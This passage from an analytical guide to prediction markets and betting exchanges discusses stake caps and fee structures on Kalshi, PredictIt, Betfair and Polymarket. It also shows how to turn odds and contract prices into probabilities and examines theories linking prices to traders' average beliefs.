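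Kalshi has such a licence, which lets it operate without stake limits, according to Bürgi and colleagues. It still set its own limits, and until early 2023 nobody could hold more than $25,000 in any contract, according to Kalshi's *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023). It later raised the limit on some contracts, including one stock-index contract whose limit went from $25,000 to $7 million.

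Since November 27, 2024, Kalshi has used "position accountability levels" instead of fixed limits on many contracts. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) defines the level as an amount of possible loss above which the exchange may impose restrictions on a trader. Traders can exceed the level unless Kalshi intervenes. Designated market makers, who have promised to keep offers posted, get higher levels. On one type of political contract, the level for ordinary members is $25,000 per strike (each separate threshold in the market).

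PredictIt's cap applies to the money a trader puts in, so it limits bets against a long shot much more than bets on it. $850 buys 8,500 Yes contracts at 10 cents but only 944 No contracts at 90 cents. It therefore takes nine people betting the maximum against the long shot to match one person betting the maximum on it. Raising the cap to $3,500 does not change this ratio.

### How much research a cap pays for

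If a Yes contract costs 60 cents and a trader correctly values it at 70 cents, the expected profit is 10 cents per contract before fees. An $850 cap limits the trader to 1,416 contracts, so the expected profit is at most $141.60.

With no cap, the profit depends on how many contracts others will sell below 70 cents. Suppose 10,000 are on offer at each whole cent from 60 to 69, which is realistic for a modest market, since Kalshi's inflation market had about that many on offer at 33 cents. The trader expects to gain 10 cents on each of the first 10,000 contracts, 9 cents on each of the next 10,000, and so on down to 1 cent. Buying them all costs $64,500, for an expected profit of $5,500.

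The trader has to pay for the research before knowing what it will find. If one investigation in five finds a mistake of this size and the rest find nothing, each investigation is worth, on average, a fifth of the profit from that mistake.

| Cap | Contracts bought | Expected profit | Most that research is worth | Cheapest remaining offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (Iowa) | 833 | $83.30 | $16.66 | 60 cents |
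| $850 (PredictIt in 2024) | 1,416 | $141.60 | $28.32 | 60 cents |
| $3,500 (PredictIt since July 2025) | 5,833 | $583.30 | $116.66 | 60 cents |
| $25,000 (Kalshi until early 2023) | 40,625 | $3,437.50 | $687.50 | 64 cents |
| None | 100,000 | $5,500.00 | $1,100.00 | 70 cents |

A trader whose time is worth $50 an hour can justify about half an hour of work under the $850 cap and 22 hours in the uncapped market. The uncapped trader moves the price from 60 cents to 70 alone. A single trader under the cap leaves it at 60, and on these assumptions about 75 more people would have to reach the same conclusion and bet the maximum before it got to 70.

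A cap deters traders less when their research applies to many contracts. A trader who used a statistical model to find the same error in 50 contracts could earn $7,080 under the $850 cap. A trader who pays for research into a single race, such as a private poll of one district, can't recover the cost this way. Capped markets should therefore be better at using general models than at uncovering facts about one event.

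Few people would put $64,500 into one bet. A common guide is the Kelly criterion, which sets the share of one's wealth to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. For a contract priced at p that the trader thinks is worth b, the share is (b − p)/(1 − p), which here is 0.10/0.40, or a quarter. Under this rule, the $850 cap restricts anyone with more than $3,400 to bet with, and the $3,500 cap anyone with more than $14,000. Whelan thinks the rule's stakes are larger than most people are comfortable with, so the cap probably restricts fewer people than these figures suggest, though it still restricts professionals.

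### What Betfair charges its winners

Betfair lets successful customers stay but takes a share of their profits on top of its ordinary commission. It introduced a "premium charge" in 2008 and in 2011 raised it to as much as 60% for some customers. On January 6, 2025, it replaced the charge with an "Expert Fee", based on profit over the previous 52 weeks. The Racing Post gives the rates as nothing below £25,000, 20% between £25,000 and £100,000, and 40% above that. Betfair expected 80% of the customers affected to pay less than before, and half to pay no extra fee.

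Whelan describes each rate as applying only to the profit within its band. On that reading, a customer who won £200,000 in a year would pay 20% of £75,000 and 40% of £100,000, a total of £55,000. The Racing Post says the fee is charged on gross profit and Whelan says net, but either way the figure is a total for the year, so losing bets should reduce the fee.

For this reason the fee damages prices less than one might expect from its size. A customer in the top band who found the mispriced contract above would keep $3,300 of the $5,500, but would still gain by buying at 69 cents and so push the price to 70. The fee does cut the value of the research from $1,100 to $660, so some mistakes will go unnoticed.

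Betfair's competitors have no such charge, yet many successful gamblers stay. Whelan attributes this to Betfair's roughly 90% share of exchange betting, which lets them place large bets without moving the odds much. Professionals are apparently willing to give up a good part of their profit to bet on this scale.

### Interest on open positions

As of December 4, 2026, Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on spare cash and open positions. It values the positions each midnight at the last traded price. Only eligible customers in the United States and its territories can earn this rate, and they need an average monthly balance of at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme in October 2024.

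Interest matters most to someone betting against a long shot. A buyer who holds a 90-cent No contract for a year gives up 3.6 cents of interest elsewhere. Kalshi pays about 3.15 cents of interest on the contract, so the buyer loses less than half a cent. A foreign customer with the same contract earns no interest, so the price has to be further off for the trade to be worthwhile.

Polymarket introduced a 4% yield in September 2025 on selected political and geopolitical markets, such as the 2028 presidential race. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket Lures Bettors With Highest 4% Yield Amid Kalshi's Weekly Volume Surge* reported that the company was paying for the yield from its own treasury to keep long-term prices accurate. Without the yield, a trader who bought No on a 2028 candidate at 90 cents could make at most 10 cents, less than the same 90 cents would have earned by the election in a savings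 account at 4%.

### Other reasons to trade

An informed trader can profit only if somebody is willing to sell a contract worth 70 cents for 60. Some of these sellers trade for reasons that have little to do with finding mistakes in the price.

Some traders are hedging, which means betting on an event to offset the harm it would do them. A firm that would lose $100,000 if a candidate won could buy 100,000 Yes contracts at 60 cents. It would then lose $60,000 whoever won, instead of risking a loss of $100,000. A cautious firm might pay 62 cents for this protection while believing that the chance was only 60%, and its purchases would raise the price above its own estimate. It is unclear how common this is. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) considered hedging as a motive on Intrade in 2012. Earlier research had linked election results to share prices,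 but they found that the link with the main stock indexes did not seem to hold that year, which removes one obvious reason to hedge.

Many others probably bet for entertainment. Whelan estimates that the average back bet on Betfair in 2024 was about £13, and Bürgi and colleagues found a median trade of $35 on Kalshi. Even with an edge of 10 cents on a 60-cent contract, a trader could expect to earn less than $6 on a $35 trade. Small trades don't prove that people bet for entertainment, though, because a large order is often filled through several smaller trades.

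People also bet on the side they already favour. In Intrade's presidential market, 87% of traders never switched between betting on Obama and betting on Romney in up to two years of trading, and another 7% leaned strongly to one side. Rothschild and Sethi conclude that traders interpreted the same news differently. Loyalty to a candidate could produce the same pattern, as could making a single bet and leaving it alone.

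The last motive is to make a candidate look stronger. One Intrade trader placed more than a third of all the money bet on Romney and about a fifth of the money bet against Obama, and lost $6.9 million. On election day, the trader kept such large offers in the order book that the price hardly moved for several hours. The trader withdrew them just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Rothschild and Sethi think the aim may have been to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They cannot rule out that the trader simply believed Romney would win, but someone who only wanted to win the bet would have had little reason to withdraw the offers at that moment.

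### The case for caps

The Romney backer's trading is the best argument for limiting stakes. Under PredictIt's 2024 rules, that trader would have needed about 8,100 accounts to lose as much. When PredictIt's cap rose to $3,500, its general counsel, David Mason, said the new cap would allow more informative markets while "preventing billionaires from distorting the odds" (PredictIt, 2025).

The same rules would also have shut out the traders on the other side. Intrade's most profitable trader, who bet mostly on Obama, made $867,059 with up to $2.1 million at risk. At the same rate of return, $850 would have earned $351. Kalshi told the CFTC in 2024 that its accountability levels would help keep prices "undistorted by position limits". Both companies have an interest in the matter, since PredictIt must have a cap and Kalshi earns fees on trading volume.

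In theory, an uncapped market corrects itself, because when someone pushes a price away from its proper value, everybody else can profit by trading against them. On election day in 2012, this failed for several hours. Traders stood to win millions of dollars, but Intrade's price came into line with Betfair's only after the Romney backer withdrew the offers. A cap prevents that kind of distortion, but it makes the price depend more on how many people favour each side, and 87% of Intrade's traders never switched sides. The caps in force in 2024 were probably too tight for elections that attract a lot of money, because an $850 limit discouraged research as well as keeping out billionaires. The case for a cap is stronger in a small market, where a few thousand dollars can move the price.

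## Turning odds and contract prices into comparable probabilities

To compare a price from Kalshi with odds from Betfair, one has to put both on the same scale and allow for the fees in each. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a quote: the best offers on both sides, the midpoint between them, or the last trade.
2. Convert it to a probability. Decimal odds D become 1/D. A Yes price in dollars is already a probability, and a No price N becomes 1 − N.
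3. Allow for fees.
4. If exactly one of the outcomes must happen, divide each probability by their total, so that they add up to 100%.

### Choosing the quote

Kalshi's website shows the price of the last Yes trade as a percentage. In the inflation market of May 2025, it showed 28% while a customer could buy Yes at 32 cents or sell it at 28. Bürgi and colleagues infer that the last taker had probably accepted a maker's bid of 28 cents. If the next taker had bought Yes at 32 cents, the displayed figure would have risen to 32% even with no news about inflation. The midpoint of the two prices, 30%, does not depend on which side traded last.

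The last trade has the advantage that two people put money on it, and it is often the only price in old data. It also works well in large samples. In Whelan's data on more than 200,000 football matches on Betfair, half of the last trades were at back odds and half at lay odds, so the errors from using one side or the other should largely cancel out. The midpoint is normally better for a single forecast, where these errors do not cancel out.

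A small trade can still move the midpoint. Buying the $33.60 worth of Yes on offer at 32 cents would have raised it to 30.5%.

On a betting exchange, the midpoint should be the average of the probabilities implied by the back and lay odds, because the midpoint of two contract prices is also an average of probabilities. Averaging the odds instead gives a lower probability when the spread is wide. For example, back odds of 50 and lay odds of 100 imply probabilities of 2% and 1%, which average 1.5%, but the average odds of 75 imply only 1.33%.

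### Adding up the implied probabilities

In the England–Serbia match, customers could back England at 1.29, the draw at 6.2 and Serbia at 14. The implied probabilities add up to 100.8%, a total called the overround. A customer had to stake €100.80 across the three outcomes to get €100 back whatever the result.

Betfair's commission makes this more expensive. A winning €1 bet on England returns 1 + 0.98 × 0.29 = €1.284 after 2% commission. Adjusting all three odds in the same way raises the overround to about 101.6%.

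| Outcome | Back odds | Implied | After 2% commission | Lay odds | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1.29 | 77.52% | 77.87% | 1.30 | 76.92% |
| Draw | 6.2 | 16.13% | 16.40% | 6.4 | 15.62% |
| Serbia | 14.0 | 7.14% | 7.28% | 14.5 | 6.90% |
| Total | | 100.8% | 101.6% | | 99.4% |

(Serbia's lay odds follow from the total of 99.4% that Whelan gives.)

For someone laying, the cost is how far the overround at lay odds falls below 100%. In high-profile matches on Betfair, the overround is typically about 101% at back odds and 99% at lay odds, according to Whelan. Bookmakers' overrounds on the England match ranged from 104.7% to 108.5%.

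### Taking the commission out of the odds

The 101.6% measures what a bettor pays, but it is the wrong adjustment for a forecast. Makers also pay commission when they win, and they allow for it in the odds they post. To recover the probability they had in mind, we have to remove that allowance, which *lowers* the probabilities implied by back odds.

Whelan works out the size of this effect for makers who know the true probability p and whom competition leaves with no profit. A maker who offers back odds D_B is laying the outcome. For each unit that a backer stakes, the maker loses D_B − 1 with probability p, and otherwise wins 1 and keeps 1 − c after commission at rate c. The maker breaks even when

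p(D_B − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − c), so D_B = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c)/p.

A maker who wants to back the outcome posts lay odds D_L. This maker wins D_L − 1, less commission, with probability p, and otherwise loses the stake of 1:

p(D_L − 1)(1 − c) = 1 − p, so D_L = 1 + (1 − p)/(p(1 − c)).

For an outcome with a probability p of 10% and a commission c of 2%, the back odds are 9.82 and the lay odds 10.18. The back odds imply a probability of 10.18% and the lay odds 9.82%, so the true probability lies in a band less than 0.4 percentage points wide. The average of the two odds exceeds the fair odds of 1/p, or 10, by c²(1 − p)/(2p(1 − c)), which is only 0.002 here.

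Solving the same equations for p gives a forecast. Back odds give p = (1 − c)/(D_B − c), and lay odds give p = 1/(1 + (D_L − 1)(1 − c)). England's probability is 77.2% from the back odds and 77.3% from the lay odds, and both give 15.9% for the draw and 7.0% for Serbia. The back-odds probabilities now add up to 100.03% and the lay-odds ones to 100.2%, so they need almost no rescaling.

These quotes come from a single busy match, and each pair was as close together as Betfair's rules allow. In quieter markets, makers may demand a profit on top of the commission, in which case removing the commission will leave a gap between the two estimates.

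### The same calculation for Kalshi

Kalshi charges takers a standard fee of 0.07P(1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. In the inflation market, a buyer of Yes at 32 cents paid a fee of 1.5 cents and could expect a profit only if the chance of Yes was above 33.5%. A buyer of No at 72 cents paid a fee of 1.4 cents and needed the chance of Yes to be below 26.6%. A trader who put the chance between these two figures had no reason to accept either offer.

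Until April 2025, Kalshi's makers paid no fee. A maker who pays no fee and breaks even would offer Yes at p and No at 1 − p, with no spread. Quotes from that period therefore need no correction for fees, however much the taker paid. The 4-cent spread must have had some other cause, such as makers wanting a profit or disagreeing with each other.

On markets that charge makers, the usual fee is 0.0175P(1 − P). For an event with a 10% chance, a maker would then break even by selling Yes at 10.16 cents or buying it at 9.84. This band is close to Betfair's because a commission on winnings costs a similar amount. Someone who buys at price P gains 1 − P if they win, which happens with a probability of about P, so a commission at rate c costs about cP(1 − P) on average, the same form as the maker fee.

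The table collects the formulas, with t for the taker's rate (0.07 on Kalshi) and m for the maker's.

| Quote | Implied probability | A taker expects a profit if the chance is | A maker breaks even if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back odds D | 1/D | above 1/(1 + (D − 1)(1 − c)) | (1 − c)/(D − c) |
| Lay odds D | 1/D | below (1 − c)/(D − c) | 1/(1 + (D − 1)(1 − c)) |
| Yes on offer at P | P | above P + tP(1 − P) | P − mP(1 − P) |
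| No on offer at N | 1 − N | below 1 − N − tN(1 − N) | 1 − N + mN(1 − N) |

The last column is the one to use for a forecast. The third column shows whether a bet is worth making.

### What the platforms charge

Fees have changed often enough that an old price may need a different correction from a new one. According to documentation from the data company Allium, Kalshi still used 0.07 for takers and 0.0175 for makers in the summer of 2026, but multiplied them by a factor that varies between series of contracts. Kalshi's *Fees* mentions possible special rates for elections, awards ceremonies and big sporting championships. Makers pay only on some markets, and only when somebody accepts their offer.

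Polymarket charged no taker fees until January 7, 2026, according to Dune, another data company. Its prices from the 2024 election therefore need no correction for trading fees. As of November 2026, Polymarket used the same kind of fee formula as Kalshi, with a rate that depended on the market's subject, and charged makers nothing. Its separate American exchange, Polymarket US, charged takers 0.10% of the contract's price in April 2026 and paid makers the same amount, according to its *Trading Fee Schedule*.

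| Platform | Taker's fee per contract | At 10 cents | At 50 cents | Maker's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard rate | 0.07P(1 − P) | 0.63 cents | 1.75 cents | None, or usually 0.0175P(1 − P) |
| Polymarket, elections and sport | 0.05P(1 − P) | 0.45 cents | 1.25 cents | None |
| Polymarket, economics and most other politics | 0.01P(1 − P) | 0.09 cents | 0.25 cents | None |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | None | 0 | 0 | None |
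| Polymarket US | 0.10% of the price | 0.01 cents | 0.05 cents | Receives 0.10% |
| Betfair | 2% of winnings | 0.18 cents on average | 0.50 cents on average | 2% of winnings |

Flat fees and rounding matter for cheap contracts. Until July 1, 2025, Kalshi charged makers a flat 0.25 cents per contract on some markets, which the gambling news site InGame pointed out was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. In an early fee schedule, Kalshi also rounded each fee up to the next whole cent, so buying a single 1-cent contract cost 2 cents. According to its *Fee Rounding*, Kalshi now rounds more finely and refunds the excess when it fills an order in several parts.

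Combination bets, or parlays, have their own fee rates. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that since August Kalshi has charged makers half the taker's rate on parlays, except those on unrelated outcomes in American football. A quote on a parlay may therefore include more for fees than a quote on one of its parts.

Fees also allow prices on two venues to differ without creating a profitable trade. Suppose Yes costs 50 cents on Kalshi while Betfair has lay odds of 1.92, which imply 52.1%. Before fees, buying on Kalshi and laying on Betfair would guarantee a gain of about 2 cents. With fees, the Kalshi contract costs 51.75 cents and the lay bet is profitable on average only if the chance is below 51.6%, so the trader would lose slightly whatever happened.

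### How fees can move the price itself

A fee may also change the price by driving some traders away. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, studied this in a model with a single market price, P, where traders' beliefs are spread evenly around the true probability and traders choose their stakes by the Kelly criterion. A trader with wealth w who believes the probability is b buys w(b − P)/(P(1 − P)) Yes contracts, where a negative number means No contracts. Without fees, purchases of Yes and No balance when P equals the average belief, which in this model is the true probability.

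Now suppose both sides pay a fee F per contract. Anyone whose belief is within F of the price stays out, so the fee removes the traders with the most accurate beliefs. But it removes the same range of beliefs on both sides, and if the remaining traders on each side still bought equal amounts, the price would stay at the true probability.

The amounts differ slightly because the fee makes a cheap contract a relatively riskier investment. At a price of 10 cents and a fee of 1 cent, a Yes buyer wants about 16% fewer contracts than a No buyer who expects the same gain per contract. The price of an unlikely outcome therefore has to fall a little below its true probability to balance demand for Yes and No.

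A commission on winnings affects the two sides of a bet unequally. At a price of 10 cents and a commission of 7%, a winning Yes buyer pays 6.3 cents and a winning No buyer pays 0.7 cents. To expect a profit, Yes buyers must believe the chance is above 10.67%, and No buyers must believe it is below 9.37%. The first threshold is 0.67 points from the price and the second is 0.63, so the commission deters slightly more people from betting on the outsider than against it. Those who still bet on the outsider also increase their stakes less as their confidence grows than those who bet against it. Both effects lower the outsider's price.

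According to the paper's abstract, a commission on winnings generally moves the price away from the true probability, while equal trading fees do not. The paper's calculations support a weaker claim. With equal fees, the price is exactly right for an even chance and roughly right for most other probabilities. For the least likely events, a flat fee of 1 cent lowers the price to about 15% below the true probability. Kalshi's formula lowers it by only about 3%, and a 7% commission on winnings by slightly less than that. How the fee is calculated therefore matters more than whether losers also pay it. Whelan also found that charging only winners, at a rate of 0.14P(1 − P), makes outsiders slightly too expensive.

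Most of these shifts are too small to be worth correcting in a forecast. An error of 3% would lower the price of an event with a 2% chance from 2 cents to 1.94. The model also assumes that both sides pay Kalshi's fee, although makers paid nothing when Whelan wrote it. Page and Clemen showed that the delay before traders get their money can push prices in the other direction.

Fees have a much larger effect on what bettors lose. With the flat 1-cent fee, buyers of the least likely outcomes lose about 25% of their money on average, even though the price is below the true probability. In Whelan's break-even model of Betfair, a taker who backs an outcome loses on average about 2c(1 − p) of the stake, which is nearly 4% on an extreme outsider and almost nothing on a near-certainty. Heavy losses on outsiders after fees therefore do not prove that their prices are too high, so a test of calibration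 has to use prices before fees.

### When to rescale

Rescaling divides each implied probability by the overround. This lowers England's probability from 77.5% to 76.9% and gives 16.0% for the draw and 7.1% for Serbia. The method is quick and needs no assumption about commission, but it reduces every probability by the same proportion, so most of the reduction falls on the favourite. Commission adds about cp(1 − p) to each probability, which is small for both strong favourites and outsiders. Rescaling lowers England's probability by 0.6 percentage points, while removing the commission lowers it by less than 0.4.

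The error is larger with bookmakers' odds because bookmakers spread their margin unevenly. Whelan found that they offered about the same odds on England as Betfair did, but an average of only 10.25 on Serbia, which implies a probability of 9.8%. Dividing by 108.5%, the highest bookmaker overround on the match, still gives Serbia 9.0%, compared with 7.0% from Betfair. Anyone comparing rescaled probabilities from an exchange and a bookmaker could mistake this margin for a difference of opinion.

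For a single Yes-or-No contract, the midpoint is simpler and better than rescaling. In the inflation market, Yes costs 32 cents and No costs 72, for a total of 104. Rescaling gives Yes a probability of 30.8%, and the midpoint gives 30%. The midpoint takes 2 cents off each price, as one would expect if makers on both sides want the same profit per contract.

Rescaling is wrong when the outcomes' probabilities need not add up to 100%. Kalshi has listed contracts on which phrases the chair of the Federal Reserve will use at a press conference, and any number of them can win. Its inflation contracts also overlap, since a figure of 0.5% pays the holders of both "above 0.3%" and "above 0.4%". For the inflation contracts, one subtracts neighbouring prices instead. If "above 0.2%" stood at 70 cents and "above 0.3%" at 30, the implied chance of exactly 0.3% would be 40%, because the official figure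 is reported to one decimal place.

Rescaling also misleads when the list leaves out some possible winners. If three candidates trade at 40, 30 and 20 cents, rescaling raises the first to 44%, which is the chance of winning *if one of the three wins*. That may be useful, but it is not the candidate's overall chance of winning.

### What prices near 0 and 100% can show

Bürgi and colleagues studied trades from 2021 to April 2025, all priced in whole cents from 1 to 99. About two-thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90, where a cent makes a large relative difference. For example, moving from 1 cent to 2 doubles the implied probability. At the 1-cent minimum, an event with a 0.2% chance is priced at five times its true probability.

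Kalshi now sets price steps separately for each market. Its developer documentation of November 2026 lists steps from a whole cent down to a hundredth of a cent. Most markets whose steps vary with price have finer steps below 10 cents and above 90. Combination bets can trade in hundredths of a cent below 1 cent and above 99. Anyone downloading the data should use the price fields in dollars, because the older fields in whole cents cannot represent these prices.

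Betfair's price steps are fixed in odds, so their size in probability varies. Above odds of 100, each step is 10. Odds of 100 imply 1% and odds of 110 imply 0.91%, a much finer step than Kalshi's old whole cents. At the other end, the shortest possible odds, 1.01, imply 99.0%, and the next, 1.02, imply 98.0%. A favourite's own back odds therefore can't imply a probability above 99.0%, but its rivals' odds can. If only two outcomes are possible and the outsider is at 200, the favourite's implied probability is 99.5%.

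The price steps also widen the band around the true probability. On Betfair, a maker who needs odds of at most 9.82 to lay the 10% outcome has to post 9.8, which implies 10.2%. A maker who needs at least 10.18 to back it has to post 10.5, which implies 9.5%. On Kalshi, where prices move in whole cents, makers who pay the usual fee would have to buy at 9 cents and sell at 11.

### Common mistakes

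**The last trade can be stale.** In Whelan's example, the team sheet shows an hour before kick-off that two of England's best players are missing. Bettors take some of the offers on Serbia, makers cancel others, and the quotes move from 14 to between 12 and 12.5. If the makers had instead cancelled all their old offers before anyone accepted them, the last trade would still be at 14, implying 7.1%, while the current quotes implied 8.0% to 8.3%. Rescaling makes the problem worse, because the last trades on different outcomes may be hours apart.

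**Mixing back and lay odds.** Adding the implied probabilities from England's lay odds of 1.30 and the back odds on the draw and Serbia gives 100.2%. This makes betting look nearly free, but no customer could have backed all three outcomes at those odds. The same mistake can make identical prices on two venues look different. If both quote 28 cents to sell and 32 to buy, comparing the buying price on one with the selling price on the other gives a gap of 4 points.

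A wide gap between buying and selling prices makes the implied probability imprecise. In the Iowa market on Congress, someone could sell the contract on a Republican House and Senate for 0.8 cents or buy it for 27.3 cents. Rescaling the five contracts' selling prices gives a probability of 1.0%, rescaling the buying prices gives 18.6%, and rescaling the midpoints gives 12.5%. The spread is too wide to justify a decimal place, so it is more honest to report a range of about 1% to 19%. Bürgi and colleagues dropped every contract whose final spread was wider than 20 cents, which would have excluded two of the five Iowa contracts.

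## What a price says about traders' beliefs

Whether a price, once corrected for fees, equals the average trader's belief depends on how much each trader bets, because someone who stakes $10,000 moves the price more than someone who stakes $10. Most of the theory on this question assumes a single price. The nearest equivalent on a real platform is the midpoint between the bid and the ask.

### Traders who bet everything

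*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) gives the most pessimistic answer about what a price reveals of traders' beliefs. It assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit, and that each has a fixed budget. Traders spend their whole budget on Yes if they think the chance of the event is above the price, and on No if they think it is below.

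Suppose every budget is $1 and a share s of the traders buy Yes at price P. A dollar buys 1/P Yes contracts or 1/(1 − P) No contracts. Since every Yes needs a matching No,

s/P = (1 − s)/(1 − P), which gives s = P.

At a price of 70 cents, then, 70% of the traders think the chance is above 70%, and 30% think it is below. The price doesn't depend on how far above or below their beliefs are. The average belief is lowest if the 70% are barely above the price and the other 30% think the event is impossible, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. It is highest if the 70% are certain of the event and the others are barely below the price, which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. In general, a price P is consistent with any average belief between P² and 2P − P².

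The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. At 5 cents it runs from 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski concludes that prices near $0 or $1 are very informative, which is true in percentage points. But a price of 5 cents would still be of little help to someone who needs to know whether a disaster has a 1% or a 9% chance.

In the model, the price is also biased, because it is closer to 50 cents than the median belief (the belief of the trader in the middle) is. At 70 cents, most traders think the chance is higher than 70%, and at 20 cents, most think it is lower than 20%. Mukhtar Ali found the same condition for racetrack betting in 1977 and suggested it as an explanation for the favourite–longshot bias.

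Traders may also learn from the price. If each moves part of the way from their original belief towards the price, nobody switches between buying and selling, so the price stays the same even though their beliefs are closer together. If everyone moves halfway, a price of 70 cents is consistent with average beliefs from 59.5% to 80.5%, a range half as wide as the original.

### Stakes that grow with confidence

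Few people bet everything they have on a slight disagreement with the price. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) replace Manski's traders with cautious ones. In their main case the traders have logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice the money. Such traders follow the Kelly criterion, as in Whelan's model of fees. A trader with wealth w and belief b buys w(b − P)/(P(1 − P)) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative.

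These purchases have to add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so it drops out, and what remains is that the sum of w(b − P) over all traders is zero. Solving for the price gives

P = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …)/(w₁ + w₂ + …).

The price is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the plain average. Gjerstad's proof does not require beliefs to be spread symmetrically around their average, although later summaries sometimes add this condition.

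He and Treich (2017) proved in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief for every possible set of beliefs. Even with logarithmic utility, this requires that traders' wealth be uncorrelated with their beliefs and that none of their other wealth depend on the event.

Differences in caution matter too. In one of He and Treich's examples, one trader puts the chance at 10% and another at 90%, so the average is 50%. If the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, the price is 25 cents. (The traders in this example have a different utility function, under which wealth does not affect the size of a bet.)

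The direction of the error depends on how cautious traders are compared with the logarithmic case. If beliefs are symmetric around their average, less cautious traders produce a price between the average belief and 50 cents, which is a favourite–longshot bias. More cautious traders produce a price further from 50 cents than the average belief, because they bet little unless they disagree strongly with the price, which gives people with extreme beliefs more influence.

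### How large the error is in practice

Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept that the price can differ from the average belief but think it usually differs little. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average, although risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps. Gjerstad tried average beliefs from 30% to 70%, with individual beliefs clustered around them. At levels of risk aversion that economists had estimated from financial data, the price was within 0.8 cents of the average.

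The price also appears to have been close to the average belief in a real case, the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, George W. Bush's contract traded at 55 cents on the prediction market Tradesports, and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush the more likely winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for distributions of belief that fit both figures, under several assumptions about risk aversion and the distribution's shape, and estimated an average belief between 54.2% and 58.6%. Manski's formula alone would allow anything from 30% to 80%. This is a fairly easy test, though, because prices near 50 cents tend to be close to the average belief under most assumptions.

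Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had direct data on beliefs, from a free contest called Probability Football. Over four seasons, an average of about 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning in the National Football League. The scoring rewarded honest estimates. A player who gave the winner an 80% chance earned 84 points, while one who gave it no chance lost 300. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out the roughly 40% of players who gave estimates of 0% or 100% in at least a tenth of their games.

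Real-money prices on the same games were close to the players' average beliefs. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50 cents, as expected of very cautious traders. A comparison of option prices with a survey of American consumers about the stock market suggested less caution than the football data did. So the evidence does not support a single correction for converting any price into an average belief.

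I trust the general finding more than any particular adjustment. When traders disagree by ordinary amounts, the price is probably within a few points of their average belief. The average could reach the ends of Manski's range only if a group of traders were certain they were right, which is hard to imagine for a football game but easier to imagine for an election.

### The same five traders at four prices

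These models assume that traders can stake any amount up to everything they own. The result depends on which trades they can make. If five traders put the chance of an event at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, their average belief is 25% and their median is 20%.

Suppose first that each of the five traders may hold at most 100 contracts and always bets the maximum. The price is then 20 cents. The two most optimistic traders buy Yes, the two most pessimistic buy No, and the one in the middle has no reason to trade. At 21 cents, three traders would want No and only two would want Yes, so the price would fall back. A limit on the number of contracts therefore produces a price equal to the median belief. The same is true on a betting exchange if everyone backs or lays for the same backer's stake, because a £10 back bet and a £10 lay bet at the same odds are two sides of one bet.

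PredictIt's cap limits money instead. With $850 each, the price is 30 cents. The three traders with lower beliefs can buy 3,643 No contracts between them at 70 cents. The most optimistic trader can buy 2,833 Yes contracts at 30 cents, and the trader who believes 30%, for whom the price is exactly fair, takes the other 810. A cap on money gives buyers of cheap contracts more influence. (If the traders each had $10,000 and followed the Kelly criterion up to the cap, the price would be 28.7 cents.)

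Without the cap, if the traders have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price is 25 cents, their average belief. If the trader who believes 10% is instead a professional with $60,000, and the others have $10,000 each, the price falls to 17.5 cents. The professional spends about $25,700 on No contracts, five times as much as the most optimistic trader spends on Yes.

| How much the traders can stake | Price | What it equals |
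|---|---|---|
| The same number of contracts | 20 cents | The median belief |
| The same amount of money | 30 cents | A belief between the median and 50% |
| Any amount, with equal wealth | 25 cents | The average belief |
| Any amount, with one rich trader | 17.5 cents | The average weighted by wealth |

The same traders could produce a price of 30 cents on a capped market and 17.5 cents on an uncapped one, so different prices need not mean that traders disagree. Which price is the better forecast depends on how the professional got the $60,000. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that if accurate traders grow richer over time, weighting beliefs by wealth should improve the forecast. It will not if the money came from elsewhere, as it may have for the trader who lost $6.9 million on Romney.

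Limits on traders' money also make the price respond less to news. As good news makes Yes contracts more expensive, the same budget buys fewer of them and more No contracts, so the price rises less than traders' beliefs do. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009) proved this in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* for risk-neutral traders with limited budgets and different initial beliefs. The price responds less when those initial beliefs are further apart.

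The list of contracts can also affect the price. Suppose two equally rich traders agree that candidate A has a 40% chance of winning, but one gives B 50% and C 10%, while the other gives B 10% and C 50%. If the only contracts are Yes and No on A, the price of A is 40 cents. If the traders can also bet on B and C separately, a formula from He and Treich puts A at 47 cents, even though both traders still give A a 40% chance.

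This happens because the traders bet against each other on B and C, and both expect to win. Each therefore expects to be richer if A loses and wants insurance against A winning, which raises A's price. The example assumes that the traders' risk aversion does not change with wealth. With logarithmic utility, the price would stay at 40 cents. The traders' disagreement is extreme, but a candidate's price in a large field may partly reflect what traders think about the other candidates.

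### What waiting for the money does to a price

We have assumed so far that bets pay out immediately. When a bet ties up money for months, a trader may stay out of the market even though the price looks wrong, and we can calculate the range of prices at which this happens.

Suppose a trader believes the chance is b, could earn a return r elsewhere over the same period, and gets no interest on the contract. A Yes contract costs P and pays b on average. It beats the alternative only if b is more than P(1 + r), so the trader buys Yes only if

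P < b/(1 + r).

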